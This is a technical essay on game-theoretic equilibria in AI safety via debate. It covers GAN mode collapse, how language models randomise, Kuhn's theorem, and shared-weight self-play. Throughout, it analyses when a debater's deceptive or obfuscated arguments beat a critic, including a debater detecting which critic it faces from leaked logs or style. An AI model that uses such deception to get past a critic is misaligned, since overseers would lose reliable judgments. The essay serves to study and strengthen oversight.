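In one of these games, both players get the same puzzle, which is to find an input that produces a given output of such a function. A player who succeeds alone wins 1 from the other, and otherwise both get 0. Players with unlimited time both solve the puzzle in every equilibrium. If the players are limited to algorithms that run in time polynomial in the length of the puzzle, guessing at random is also an equilibrium, because neither player has more than a negligible chance of doing better. Debate researchers call a deceptive argument obfuscated if its flaw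 takes too long to find, and such an argument could have the same effect in a debate.

Another game has an equilibrium only when players have unlimited computing time. The players face a series of increasingly hard one-way puzzles, and each tries to solve more of them than the other. With unlimited time, both solve every puzzle, which is an equilibrium. With polynomial-time algorithms, there isn't even an approximate equilibrium, because a player can always solve more puzzles by switching to a slower polynomial-time algorithm, just as a player can always name a larger number in the game of naming the larger number. A network of fixed size can't keep increasing its computation in this way.

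Halpern and colleagues' last example limits players to *T* computing steps. They first play matching pennies, in which each chooses a bit and one player wins if the bits match, the other if they differ. They then use their remaining steps to print characters, and whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. Drawing a random bit takes at least one step. A player who randomises could do at least as well in matching pennies by always choosing its best bit, and could use the saved step to print. But if neither player randomises, one of them can win matching pennies by changing its bit. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1. This holds even if only finitely many programs are available. Nash's existence theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that randomising uses no computing steps.

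The mixture of D1 and D2 relied on the same assumption. If a trainer stores both critics and picks one by coin toss, the choice uses none of either network's capacity. A single network that had to imitate this mixture would need enough capacity for both skills, and it could then play D12 instead.

### A generator that produces too few images

GANs can also have misleading equilibria, in which the generator produces only a small selection of images but appears to reproduce the whole data distribution. This is the equivalent of lying in a debate.

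Corollary 3.2 of Arora and colleagues, their result on memorisation, gives a size at which such a selection is large enough. They measure the difference between two distributions by how much the best permitted discriminator gains over one that always answers 1/2:

$$d(\mu,\nu) \;=\; \max_{D}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\varphi(D(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\big[\varphi(1-D(x))\big]\Big) \;-\; 2\varphi(1/2).$$

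Let *μ* be the true distribution, and let *μ̂* give equal probability to each of *m* random points from it. If the discriminator has *p* parameters and

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\varphi\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where *c* is a universal constant and the other symbols are as in the mixture theorem, then *d*(*μ*, *μ̂*) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−p</sup>. Ignoring the logarithm, about *p*/ε² points are enough to fool every permitted discriminator.

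The proof uses the same sampling argument as for mixtures of generators, with data points in place of networks, so the earlier count also applies here. With 16-bit weights, scores between 0 and 1 and the Wasserstein payoff, about 555 images per discriminator parameter are enough for ε = 0.1. That is 555 million images for a discriminator with a million parameters, though far fewer may be enough to fool a particular discriminator.

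A discriminator large enough to store the sample could tell the generator's output from real data. If the data are continuous, a discriminator with no size limit would raise the payoff of the original GAN from −1.386 to its maximum of 0. Arora and colleagues note that giving a small discriminator more real data doesn't help, because the obstacle is its size.

In the debate with only D1, lying wins 0.9 and honesty 0.6, so the debater has a reason to lie. By contrast, the misleading generator, which reproduces only the sample, has nearly the same payoff as one that reproduces all the data, so there is little incentive to choose one over the other. If both are available, each forms an approximate equilibrium with the constant discriminator.

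### Testing GANs for missing variety

The corollary shows that such equilibria are possible, but training might still avoid them. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether it does by using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. A sample of roughly √*N* items from *N* equally likely possibilities has a good chance of containing a duplicate. They generated a batch of images, used a program to select the 20 most similar pairs, and checked these by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of size *s* often contained duplicates, they estimated that the generator could produce about *s*² different images.

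They trained several GANs on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities:

| GAN | Batch with at least a 50% chance of duplicates | Estimated number of faces |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN | about 400 | below 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs | about 400 | below 160,000 |
| ALI, which also trains an encoder | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

The first two estimates are smaller than the training set, but the duplicated faces were new ones, not copies of training images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, a stacked GAN needed batches of only 50 to repeat a car or a frog, which suggests it could produce about 2,500 different images of each. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships it needed batches of 500.

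Squaring the batch size gives only a rough estimate of how many different images a generator can produce. If all images were equally likely, a 50 per cent chance of a duplicate among 400 would imply about 115,000 images. The chance among 640 would then be 83 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent that Arora and Zhang report. But a generator that produced one image a tenth of the time would soon repeat it, however many others it could make, so the test can't give an exact count. Arora and Zhang argue that producing one image so often would itself be a failure. The test also requires sharp images, and their results for photographs of bedrooms were inconclusive.

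The corollary suggests that larger discriminators should force more variety. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs that differed only in the width of the discriminator, from 16 to 128 channels in the first layer. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test, but the result fits the theory. So does the failure of the three-part mixture to add variety, because the discriminator's size determines how small a selection can fool it.

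Later work used the test as a routine check. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used a face-recognition network instead of inspection by eye, and estimated that its generator could produce 60,000 faces after training on 20,000. Although ALI had a better result, *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that the training objectives of GANs with encoders can't rule out a lack of variety either. These GANs are now mostly of historical interest. Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images instead of competing with a discriminator. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes them as generally less prone to a lack of variety, although some prompts still produce nearly the same image every time.

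### Whether a better discriminator can prevent this

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, argue that a discriminator only has to detect the distributions with too little variety that the generator can produce, not every possible one. This is the same effect as removing O2 from the debate. A small discriminator that could never detect a generator concentrating on a few memorised images may still be sufficient if the generator can't do that.

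For example, suppose the generator produces normal distributions in *d* dimensions, with limits on how far their means and spreads can vary. A discriminator with a single ReLU unit then detects at least a fraction of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

of the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions, where *σ*<sub>min</sub> and *σ*<sub>max</sub> are the smallest and largest permitted spreads. With 100 dimensions and equal spreads, that is about a tenth. If the payoff is close to zero, the distance must be small too. Bai and colleagues prove similar results for generators that are invertible networks, with discriminators that have one more layer than the generator.

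They therefore suspect that the lack of variety in practice comes from poor training. They mention anecdotal evidence that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's images from real ones. If so, those GANs had not reached any equilibrium, even a misleading one. Arora and Zhang's experiment doesn't settle whether poor training is the cause, because a larger discriminator might increase variety either by training better or by representing more functions.

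Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, show that for some generators, even a much larger discriminator probably can't ensure that the generator learns the target distribution. Their argument relies on pseudorandom generators, functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. A function that turns 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so it misses almost all of them. Chen and colleagues build such functions into ReLU networks with a constant number of layers. If a standard type of pseudorandom generator exists, no discriminator of polynomial size can distinguish the network's output from the target as the networks grow, although the two stay far apart in Wasserstein distance. This holds even when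 another generator could reproduce the target exactly. An exponentially large discriminator could distinguish them but would be too large to build.

Bai and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with this, because it covers only particular classes of generators. Chen and colleagues' generators are deliberately constructed, and their theorem doesn't show that training would find them. But in an experiment, a discriminator trained by standard methods could not distinguish the output of one proposed pseudorandom generator from random strings.

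Proving that a generator fools all discriminators of a given size is harder still. Chen and colleagues show that an unconditional proof, even for certain discriminators of constant depth and only slightly more than linear size, would settle long-standing open problems about the power of circuits. The same difficulty may arise in debate. If a trainer finds a critic that exposes a dishonest debater, the previous pair was not an equilibrium, but such a critic may exist among the networks of the permitted size even if the trainer fails to find it.

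## What randomness a single language model can supply

In the debate with two deceptive arguments, a critic with room for one skill can still make honesty the debater's best strategy if it mixes D1 and D2. A single language model picks its words at random, but it may not be able to supply this mixture. That depends on whether the random draw selects the next word, a plan for the whole debate, or a complete set of weights.

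### Sampling, seeds and secret checkpoints

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program, the decoder, draws one token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes all the randomness to the decoder. With the same weights, context, decoding procedure and numerical environment, and the random number generator in the same state, the model always produces the same text. Sampling from the network is a behavioural strategy, not a mixed one, because its weights stay fixed and so define a single rule for turning transcripts into probabilities.

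A trainer can also draw something random once, before the debate, such as a number (a seed) or a persona like "a sceptical statistician", and put it in the model's private instructions. The model can then read it at every later step. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, works this way. Gidel and colleagues describe its policy as depending on the state of the game and on a variable *z*, which encodes how to begin constructing units and buildings and comes from a distribution based on expert human players. One set of weights can therefore follow many opening plans.

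The remaining option is to store several trained networks (checkpoints) and secretly pick one at random before each debate. Only this option is a mixed strategy over weights, which is what the existence theorems use.

The costs differ. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so for networks with a billion 16-bit parameters they are approximately:

| Method | Storage | Operations for a 500-token reply | Skills available |
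|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling each token | 2 GB | 10¹² | those of one network |
| Seed or persona | 2 GB | 10¹², plus reading the seed | those of one network |
| Secret choice between two checkpoints | 4 GB | 10¹² | those of two networks |

A secret choice among *k* checkpoints multiplies storage by *k* but leaves the computation unchanged, because only one network runs in each debate.

In the two-critic debate, only the secret choice helps. Tossing a coin to choose between two stored checkpoints supplies the mixture that makes honesty the debater's best choice. Suppose instead that the critic's weights hold only D1. The critic doesn't know a rebuttal to O2, and sampling won't produce one by luck. If the rebuttal has to contain 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, uniformly random text has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching it, so the debater keeps winning 90 per cent of the time with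 O2. A seed doesn't help either. It could work like the random input to Arora and colleagues' selector network, but the weights hold no second skill for it to select.

Sampling does help when the network can already produce every reply and lacks only the ability to choose correctly. For example, the critic made of a single threshold unit has two replies, A and B, and has to match them to four deceptive arguments, which no single unit can do. Suppose the unit's total sets the probability of reply A instead of deciding the reply outright. The unit adds up weighted features, so its totals for the two arguments that need A have the same sum as its totals for the two that need B. It therefore can't make A more likely than B for both arguments in the first pair and less likely for both in the second. Its best guarantee comes from choosing A or B with equal probability, which exposes each deception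 half the time.

| Critic | Winning rate of the best deception |
|---|---|
| One unit, fixed reply | 0.9 |
| One unit, sampled reply | 0.5 |
| One of four units, drawn in secret | 0.3 |
| Network with two hidden units | 0.1 |

Honesty wins 0.6, so sampling alone is enough for an honest equilibrium here, with one fixed set of weights on each side. The secret draw still does better because each of the four units judges three out of four arguments correctly, while the sampling unit only guesses.

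The debater must not learn which critic was drawn. It might find out from a leaked log, from the critic's style, or because the trainer uses the same checkpoint for a hundred debates in a row. If the critic speaks before the debater has to choose a deception, and D1 and D2 open differently, the debater can tell from the opening which one it faces. The mixed equilibrium of the whole debate still exists in that case, but it may be worse for the critic.

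### Kuhn's theorem

A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has observed or done. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for such a player, every mixed strategy (choosing a whole strategy at random before play) has an equivalent behavioural strategy (randomising at each decision), and vice versa. Equivalent strategies produce the same distribution of outcomes against every opponent.

Main and Randour (2022), in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies*, give the conversion. Call each pure strategy a plan, and say that a plan fits a history *h* if it would have made all of the player's own moves in *h*. The behavioural strategy then chooses action *a* after *h* with probability

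$$\sigma(a\mid h) \;=\; \frac{\Pr(\text{the plan fits } h \text{ and chooses } a)}{\Pr(\text{the plan fits } h)}.$$

The player never draws a plan. It acts at each step as an observer would predict, given its own moves so far.

The same idea applies to language models that sample their words. Suppose a trainer tosses a coin to pick one of two networks. Network 1 begins with "However" 90 per cent of the time and network 2 does 30 per cent of the time. A single model that imitates the pair should begin with "However" 60 per cent of the time. After that word, the probability that the trainer had picked network 1 would be 0.45/0.6, or 75 per cent, so the model should weight the two networks' predictions for the next word three to one in favour of network 1. It then updates the weights after every word. The transcript contains everything it needs for this, so a model with its whole transcript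 in context has perfect recall and, with no limit on size, could imitate any mixture of networks.

A single network that imitates a coin toss between two networks may exceed the size limit. Unless the two have a lot in common, the imitator needs both sets of predictions at every step, which doubles the parameters and the computation. Tossing a coin and running the chosen network doubles only the storage. Kuhn's theorem guarantees that an equivalent behavioural strategy exists, but not that a network of the same size can represent it.

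Main and Randour show how large the difference can be for finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of memory states. In their example there are *n* plans, one for each of *n* topics. The opponent can raise any topic. Plan *m* gives a special answer on topic *m* and a standard answer on all the others, and at the end the player has to name its topic. A player who draws a plan at the start only has to remember which one it drew, and that takes *n* states. A player who randomises at each step must remember every topic on which it has already given the standard answer, since it can no longer name those. That takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 states:

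| Plans | States, plan drawn at the start | States, randomising at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

A neural network needs only 30 bits, one per topic, to keep track of a billion states, and a language model can look up its old answers in the transcript. For such a model, working out what every plan would do takes more computation than remembering what it has done.

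The reverse conversion can also greatly increase the size of a strategy. An automaton with one state can toss a coin in every round of a game. Over 20 rounds this produces 2²⁰ different sequences of moves, so an equivalent mixture needs about a million deterministic plans. In an endless game, no finite number of plans is enough. Main and Randour also prove that automata that randomise both their starting state and their actions can do things that neither kind of randomisation can do alone. A sampling model with a private seed combines the two in the same way, although their theorem covers automata, not networks.

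### When the context is too short

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves, under some technical conditions, that behavioural strategies match mixed ones only if the player has perfect recall. A language model loses perfect recall when a debate outgrows its context window and the software drops the oldest statements.

Suppose a debater gives an opening and a closing argument, and in each it uses one of two lines of argument, X or Y. By the closing, the opening is no longer in its context, and nothing still there reveals which line it used. The critic has to decide in advance which line to prepare for. The debater wins if it uses the same line both times and the critic has prepared for the other. Otherwise it loses.

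Let the debater open with X with probability *p* and close with X with probability *q*, and let the critic prepare for X with probability *c*. Because the debater can't remember its opening, the two draws are independent, and it wins with probability

$$pq(1-c) \;+\; (1-p)(1-q)\,c.$$

There is no equilibrium. If *c* is above 1/2, the debater does best to use Y both times, and the critic should then prepare for Y. If *c* is below 1/2, the debater does best to use X both times, and the critic should then prepare for X. If *c* is exactly 1/2, the debater's best replies are to use X both times or Y both times, because any randomising risks a mismatch between opening and closing. Either reply is predictable, so the critic does better by preparing for it.

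In 2008, Philipp Wichardt published a counterexample: a finite two-player game with imperfect recall that has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Von Neumann's theorem still applies to mixed strategies. If the debater tosses a coin before the debate to choose between using X twice and using Y twice, it wins half the time whatever the critic does. Without the coin toss, it can guarantee winning at most 1/4 of the time, with *p* = *q* = 1/2. The minimax gap for behavioural strategies is therefore 1/4.

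Gradient training could get stuck in this game. At *p* = *q* = *c* = 1/2, no small change to any one probability affects the result, so all the gradients are zero. But the debater could raise its winning rate from 1/4 to 1/2 by moving *p* and *q* to 1 together.

A one-bit random seed solves the problem, which sampling at each step can't do. If the instructions that stay in context include a randomly chosen "X" or "Y", the model can base both statements on that letter. It needs no new skill, since it could already argue either line.

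Imperfect recall also makes equilibria hard to compute. A forgetful player resembles a team whose members can't tell each other what they have done, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) reviews results on both. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved that computing a mixed equilibrium in such games is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every game. They also showed that finding the pure strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is probably harder still, because it is complete for Σ₂<sup>P</sup>, a class that contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, compares several equilibrium concepts for these games and their complexity. These are worst-case results about arbitrary games, and equilibria of a particular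 debate may be much easier to compute.

### The limits of a single token

A smaller obstacle is the softmax layer that language models usually end in. The network condenses the context into a list of *d* numbers, *h*. A fixed matrix then turns *h* into a score for each token, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Such a layer may be unable to produce a mixture of two distributions even if it can produce each of them.

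Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "no", "maybe" and "yes", with *d* = 1 and scores −*h*, 0 and *h*:

| | no | maybe | yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 |
| *h* = −3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Even mixture of the two | 0.476 | 0.047 | 0.476 |
| *h* = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The layer can assign nearly all the probability to "yes" or nearly all of it to "no", but it can't split nearly all of it evenly between them. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely only at *h* = 0, where "maybe" is just as likely as either. Similarly, averaging pictures of a cat and a dog pixel by pixel produces a blur of the two.

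Zhilin Yang and colleagues described the general problem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). Their matrix *A* contains the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. As *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates their theorem, if *d* is less than the rank of *A* minus 1, the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, however powerful the rest of the network is. Yang and colleagues' remedy was to average several softmax distributions, which again builds a mixture into the network.

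The bottleneck matters less for debate than the theorem may suggest, because a model writes many tokens. In the example, it could write a random digit in its private reasoning, then answer "yes" if the digit is even and "no" if it is odd. The digit nearly determines the answer, and the two answers still occur in the right proportions. The limit affects only choices that the model must make in a single token, and only if *d* is too small for the distributions involved.

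### When randomising has a cost

Writing a random digit before choosing a move takes extra tokens, and a game can lose an equilibrium when extra computation lowers a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass (2014) show this in *Algorithmic Rationality* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player chooses a program. Each player's payoff is its result in the game, minus 1 if its program is deterministic or 2 if it randomises.

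This version of rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium, for much the same reason as matching pennies with a limit on computing steps. A player who randomises can switch to its best single move, which does at least as well and avoids the penalty of 1 for randomising. But if neither player randomises, one of them can always gain by changing its move. The same argument works for any positive penalty.

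Halpern and Pass also consider a variant in which the first 10,000 steps don't reduce a player's payoff. A program with only fair coins still can't produce probabilities of exactly 1/3 in a limited time, because after *T* tosses every probability is a whole number divided by 2<sup>*T*</sup>, and 1/3 can't be written that way. So this game has no exact equilibrium either, but players can come very close to one. A player can toss two coins, play rock, paper or scissors on three of the four outcomes, and toss again on the fourth. The chance of still being undecided after 10 attempts is about one in a million.

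In Halpern and Pass's framework, an equilibrium always exists if randomising does not itself reduce a player's utility and some further conditions hold, including that there are finitely many programs to choose from. They also note that Kuhn's equivalence between mixed and behavioural strategies can fail when randomising does reduce utility.

Some training methods deduct reward for long reasoning, and this could act as such a charge. Suppose, for illustration, that a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and each reasoning token reduces the reward by 0.0001. A model that needs 200 tokens to randomise properly then loses 0.02 per game, and two models that both do so are in a 0.02-equilibrium. Against an opponent that randomises properly, the tokens earn nothing, so training steadily favours removing them. A model that has dropped them becomes predictable, and an opponent that adapts can beat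 it every time. The effect would disappear if the model learned to put the right probabilities directly on its next token, which takes no extra tokens.

A seed drawn once also has to be long enough. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) reports that equilibrium play in a repeated zero-sum game requires randomness that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This can't apply if a single round has a pure equilibrium. A hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors take about 158 random bits, whereas a choice among ten personas supplies 3.3. Halpern and Pass suggest that a short seed can still be enough if it is expanded into a pseudorandom sequence and the opponent lacks the computing power to distinguish that sequence from a random one.

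### How well language models randomise

A language model could in principle put the correct probability on each option, but recent tests suggest that current models do this poorly when asked. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. When each number came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed on 7 per cent of the distributions and the best on 40 per cent. A model can correct for its earlier numbers when they are in its context, but a debater that starts each debate with an empty context has no record of its earlier choices.

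One of the distributions was a coin that should land on 1 with probability 0.7. In separate calls, six of the models were off by slightly more than 0.3, about the error a model would have if it always answered 1. They apparently gave the more likely answer instead of sampling.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses on 448 problems, including named distributions, short programs with random output and lists to shuffle. A model passes a problem if a standard test can't distinguish 100 of its answers from true samples. Nemotron 3 Super passed 33 per cent, GPT-5.4 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 5 per cent, while an ordinary random number generator passed them all. On a subset of the problems, reasoning before answering added at most 3.5 percentage points for the four models tested.

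These tests are stricter than a debate requires. In the two-critic debate, for example, a moderately biased choice between D1 and D2 still makes honesty optimal. A more relevant measure is how much an opponent can gain from the bias, which Gu, De and colleagues (2026) measured in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one on each request, and to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit them. Against a uniform guard, an attacker succeeds 75 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew the models' habits would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time, because each model had one server that it hardly ever inspected. Exploitability, the attacker's gain over the uniform case, was therefore about 0.25 for the worst two models, the largest value possible in this game.

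Language models often work out the correct strategy in their reasoning. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), they calculated the correct probabilities for a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs but then failed to follow them. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the act of randomising by offering models random choices that the system has already generated.

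Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to make models worse at randomising. Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit and read the probabilities directly from the network. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit between 5 and 14 per cent, while the post-trained version put 66 per cent on a single digit. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, where post-trained models were easier for a simple deterministic opponent to beat. This matters for debate because the debaters would be post-trained models with further training. That training might teach them to randomise, since predictable debaters would lose more often. None of these tests used models trained to play the game in question.

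Raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, helps only partly. In *UnpredictaBench*, Nemotron's pass rate on text and code problems rose from 5 per cent at a temperature of 0.1 to a peak of about 40 per cent at 1.2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10, but their models still failed the tests and answered in the wrong format more often as the temperature rose. The wording of a request also matters. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language and heavily biased in another. Most models did much better when asked for a random four-digit PIN.

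Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, exploit the fact that models are better at producing random-looking text than at making a random choice. Their prompt tells the model to write a random string and then compute its choice from the string. A common method is to add up the character codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. Even biased characters give a nearly fair result if there are enough of them. If the characters are independent and *D* measures how far each one's remainder is from uniform (in total variation distance), then the choice among *M* options is off by at most

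$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\,(2D)^n$$

after *n* characters, apart from the error of measuring it with finitely many samples. With three options and *D* = 0.25, ten characters bring this below 0.001.

In Misaki and Akiba's experiments, the prompt brought DeepSeek-R1's choices between two equally likely options much closer to even. The typical split, converted from the paper's measure of divergence, went from about 76–24 to about 58–42. If a model with these splits chose between D1 and D2, the better deception would win about 71 per cent of the time without the prompt and 56 per cent with it. Honesty wins 60 per cent of the time, so a debater would do better to deceive in the first case and to be honest in the second. Misaki and Akiba also found that accuracy improves with the length of the reasoning, which a length penalty would limit.

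The method depends on the model producing a different string each time. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its "random" strings with the same characters, such as "K7mP9xQ2", and that the resulting samples were biased. The paper proposes comparing two strings instead of using one.

A trainer can avoid most of these difficulties by supplying the random number from outside the model. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a given seed into a sample from a simple target distribution, although they make mistakes when the conversion is complicated. The software that runs the debate could therefore put a fresh random number in each debater's private instructions. The opponent must not be able to see that number, even if the opponent is a copy of the same model.

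## When one set of weights plays both sides

In self-play, one network often plays both debaters, or both attacker and defender, and the prompt sets its role. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. Sharing the weights saves memory, and any improvement in one role gives the other a stronger opponent. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arrangement for safety training, in which one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful replies and also answers them. An equilibrium is defined by what one player could gain by changing while the other stays fixed, but when both players share their weights, training one also changes the other.

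### Equilibrium between a network and its copy

Suppose a debate has two roles, a debater and a critic. Let *F*(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) be the debater's probability of winning minus 1/2 when the weights *θ*₁ play the debater and *θ*₂ play the critic. For a fair comparison, two networks can debate twice and swap roles. The average score of *θ*′ against *θ* is then

$$S(\theta',\theta) \;=\; \tfrac12\big[F(\theta',\theta) - F(\theta,\theta')\big],$$

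which is its average winning rate minus 1/2. Every network scores 0 against its own copy. The weights *θ* are a symmetric equilibrium if *S*(*θ*′, *θ*) ≤ 0 for every permitted *θ*′. In other words, if another network of the same size replaces one of the two copies, it does no better than break even.

The value of this game is 0. Either side can break even by copying the other's mixture of networks, so neither can guarantee more than 0. But there may be no single network that guarantees 0. Suppose there are three deceptive arguments, O1, O2 and O3, and a network has room for one of them and one rebuttal. As in the earlier debates, an exposed argument wins with probability 0.1 and an unexposed one with probability 0.9.

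| Network | Argument it uses as debater | Argument it exposes as critic |
|---|---|---|
| A | O1 | O2 |
| B | O2 | O3 |
| C | O3 | O1 |

A beats B 90 per cent of the time in either role, because A exposes B's O2 and B can't expose A's O1. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A. Each network has an opponent that scores 0.4 against it, so none of them is an equilibrium. Allowing the other six combinations of a deception and a rebuttal doesn't produce one, because every network still has an opponent that exposes its deception and uses one it can't expose.

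An honest network comes closer to equilibrium. Suppose it argues for the correct answer, which wins 60 per cent of the time against any critic, and can expose one deception. Its best opponent uses a different deception and wins 90 per cent of the time as debater and 40 per cent as critic, or 65 per cent on average. A network playing its own copy averages 50 per cent, so two copies of the honest network are a 0.15-equilibrium, the best that any single network achieves here.

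If each side draws A, B or C with equal probability, no other network can do better than break even, so this mixture is an equilibrium. But the two sides must draw separately. If a trainer draws one checkpoint to play both sides, it always plays against its own copy, and none of the three can expose its own deception. The debater then wins 90 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the draws are separate.

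### Fitting two roles into one network

A shared network that doesn't know its role has to behave the same way on both sides. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how costly this can be with a cooperative game. An even number *n* of agents each choose 0 or 1. They all receive 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and otherwise they receive nothing. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If they all share one policy that chooses 1 with probability *p*, their expected reward is

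$$2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2} \;\le\; \frac{2}{2^n},$$

with equality at *p* = 1/2. The best shared policy earns 1/2 with two agents, but only about 0.002 with ten.

Role prompts solve the problem in this game. If each agent's prompt gives its number, such as "you are agent 7 of 10", the network can output 0 for the first five agents and 1 for the rest, and the agents earn 1 again. More generally, role prompts let the players behave differently, but one network must be able to produce both behaviours.

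Suppose *w*\* and *θ*\* are a pure equilibrium between separate networks of a given size. If one network of that size can behave like *w*\* in one role and like *θ*\* in the other, sharing weights preserves the equilibrium. Two copies of that network are in equilibrium because any network that could replace one of them was already available to that player and would not have improved its payoff. A network of roughly twice the size can usually hold both behaviours, but then the possible replacements are also twice as large, and the original equilibrium doesn't rule out that one of them does better.

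Sharing does have a cost when the roles compete for capacity. Suppose a network has attack skill *a* and defence skill *d*, which together can't exceed 1, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.4(*a* − *d*). Two separate networks have a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker puts everything into attack, the defender puts everything into defence, and half of the attacks succeed. A shared network has to divide its capacity:

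| Share spent on attack | Attacks that succeed in self-play | Against a specialist attacker | With a specialist defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In each row, at least one role would do better with different weights. But any two of these networks tie when they play each other in both roles, because each network loses as defender what it gains as attacker. They are therefore all symmetric equilibria, even though their attack success rates range from 10 to 90 per cent.

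If attack skill matters more than defence skill, the result is worse for the defender. For example, if attacks succeed with probability 0.5 + 0.4*a* − 0.2*d*, the only symmetric equilibrium puts all the capacity into attack, and 90 per cent of attacks succeed, compared with 70 per cent against a separate defender.

To rule this out, we have to apply the usual equilibrium condition to each role on its own:

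$$F(\theta',\theta) \;\le\; F(\theta,\theta) \;\le\; F(\theta,\theta') \quad\text{for all } \theta'.$$

Any network that meets this condition is also a symmetric equilibrium, but the table shows that not every symmetric equilibrium meets the condition. The two are equivalent if a network can change its behaviour in one role without affecting the other. In language models the roles probably overlap, and sharing weights may even help, since a model that knows how an attack works may be better at recognising one. How much capacity the roles compete for is an empirical question.

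### Where shared-weight training comes to rest

The equilibrium condition concerns what a second network could gain against the current one, but a training update replaces both copies. If training moves from A to C because C beats A, the next debates are between two copies of C. The next update may lead to B, and the one after that back to A. Training could repeat this cycle indefinitely, with each network beating the one before it 90 per cent of the time.

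Changing both sides at once can undo the gain that each change would bring alone. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two cooperating agents draw numbers from normal distributions with means −0.25 and 0.25, and their reward is the product of the two numbers. The expected reward is −0.0625. The training method can move each mean by at most 1 per update. If only the first agent moves, to 0.75, the expected reward rises to about 0.19, and it rises by the same amount if only the second agent moves, to −0.75. But if both move, it falls to about −0.56. Kuba and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents one after the other, so that each responds to the earlier changes, but this doesn't work when both agents are the same network.

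For a zero-sum game, the average update in *SPIRAL* is proportional to

$$g(\theta) \;=\; \nabla_1 F(\theta,\theta) \;-\; \nabla_2 F(\theta,\theta),$$

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to the weights in the maximiser's role and ∇₂ the gradient with respect to the weights in the minimiser's role. Training comes to rest when *g* is zero. For this, the two gradients only have to be equal, whereas an equilibrium in the interior of the set of weights requires both of them to be zero.

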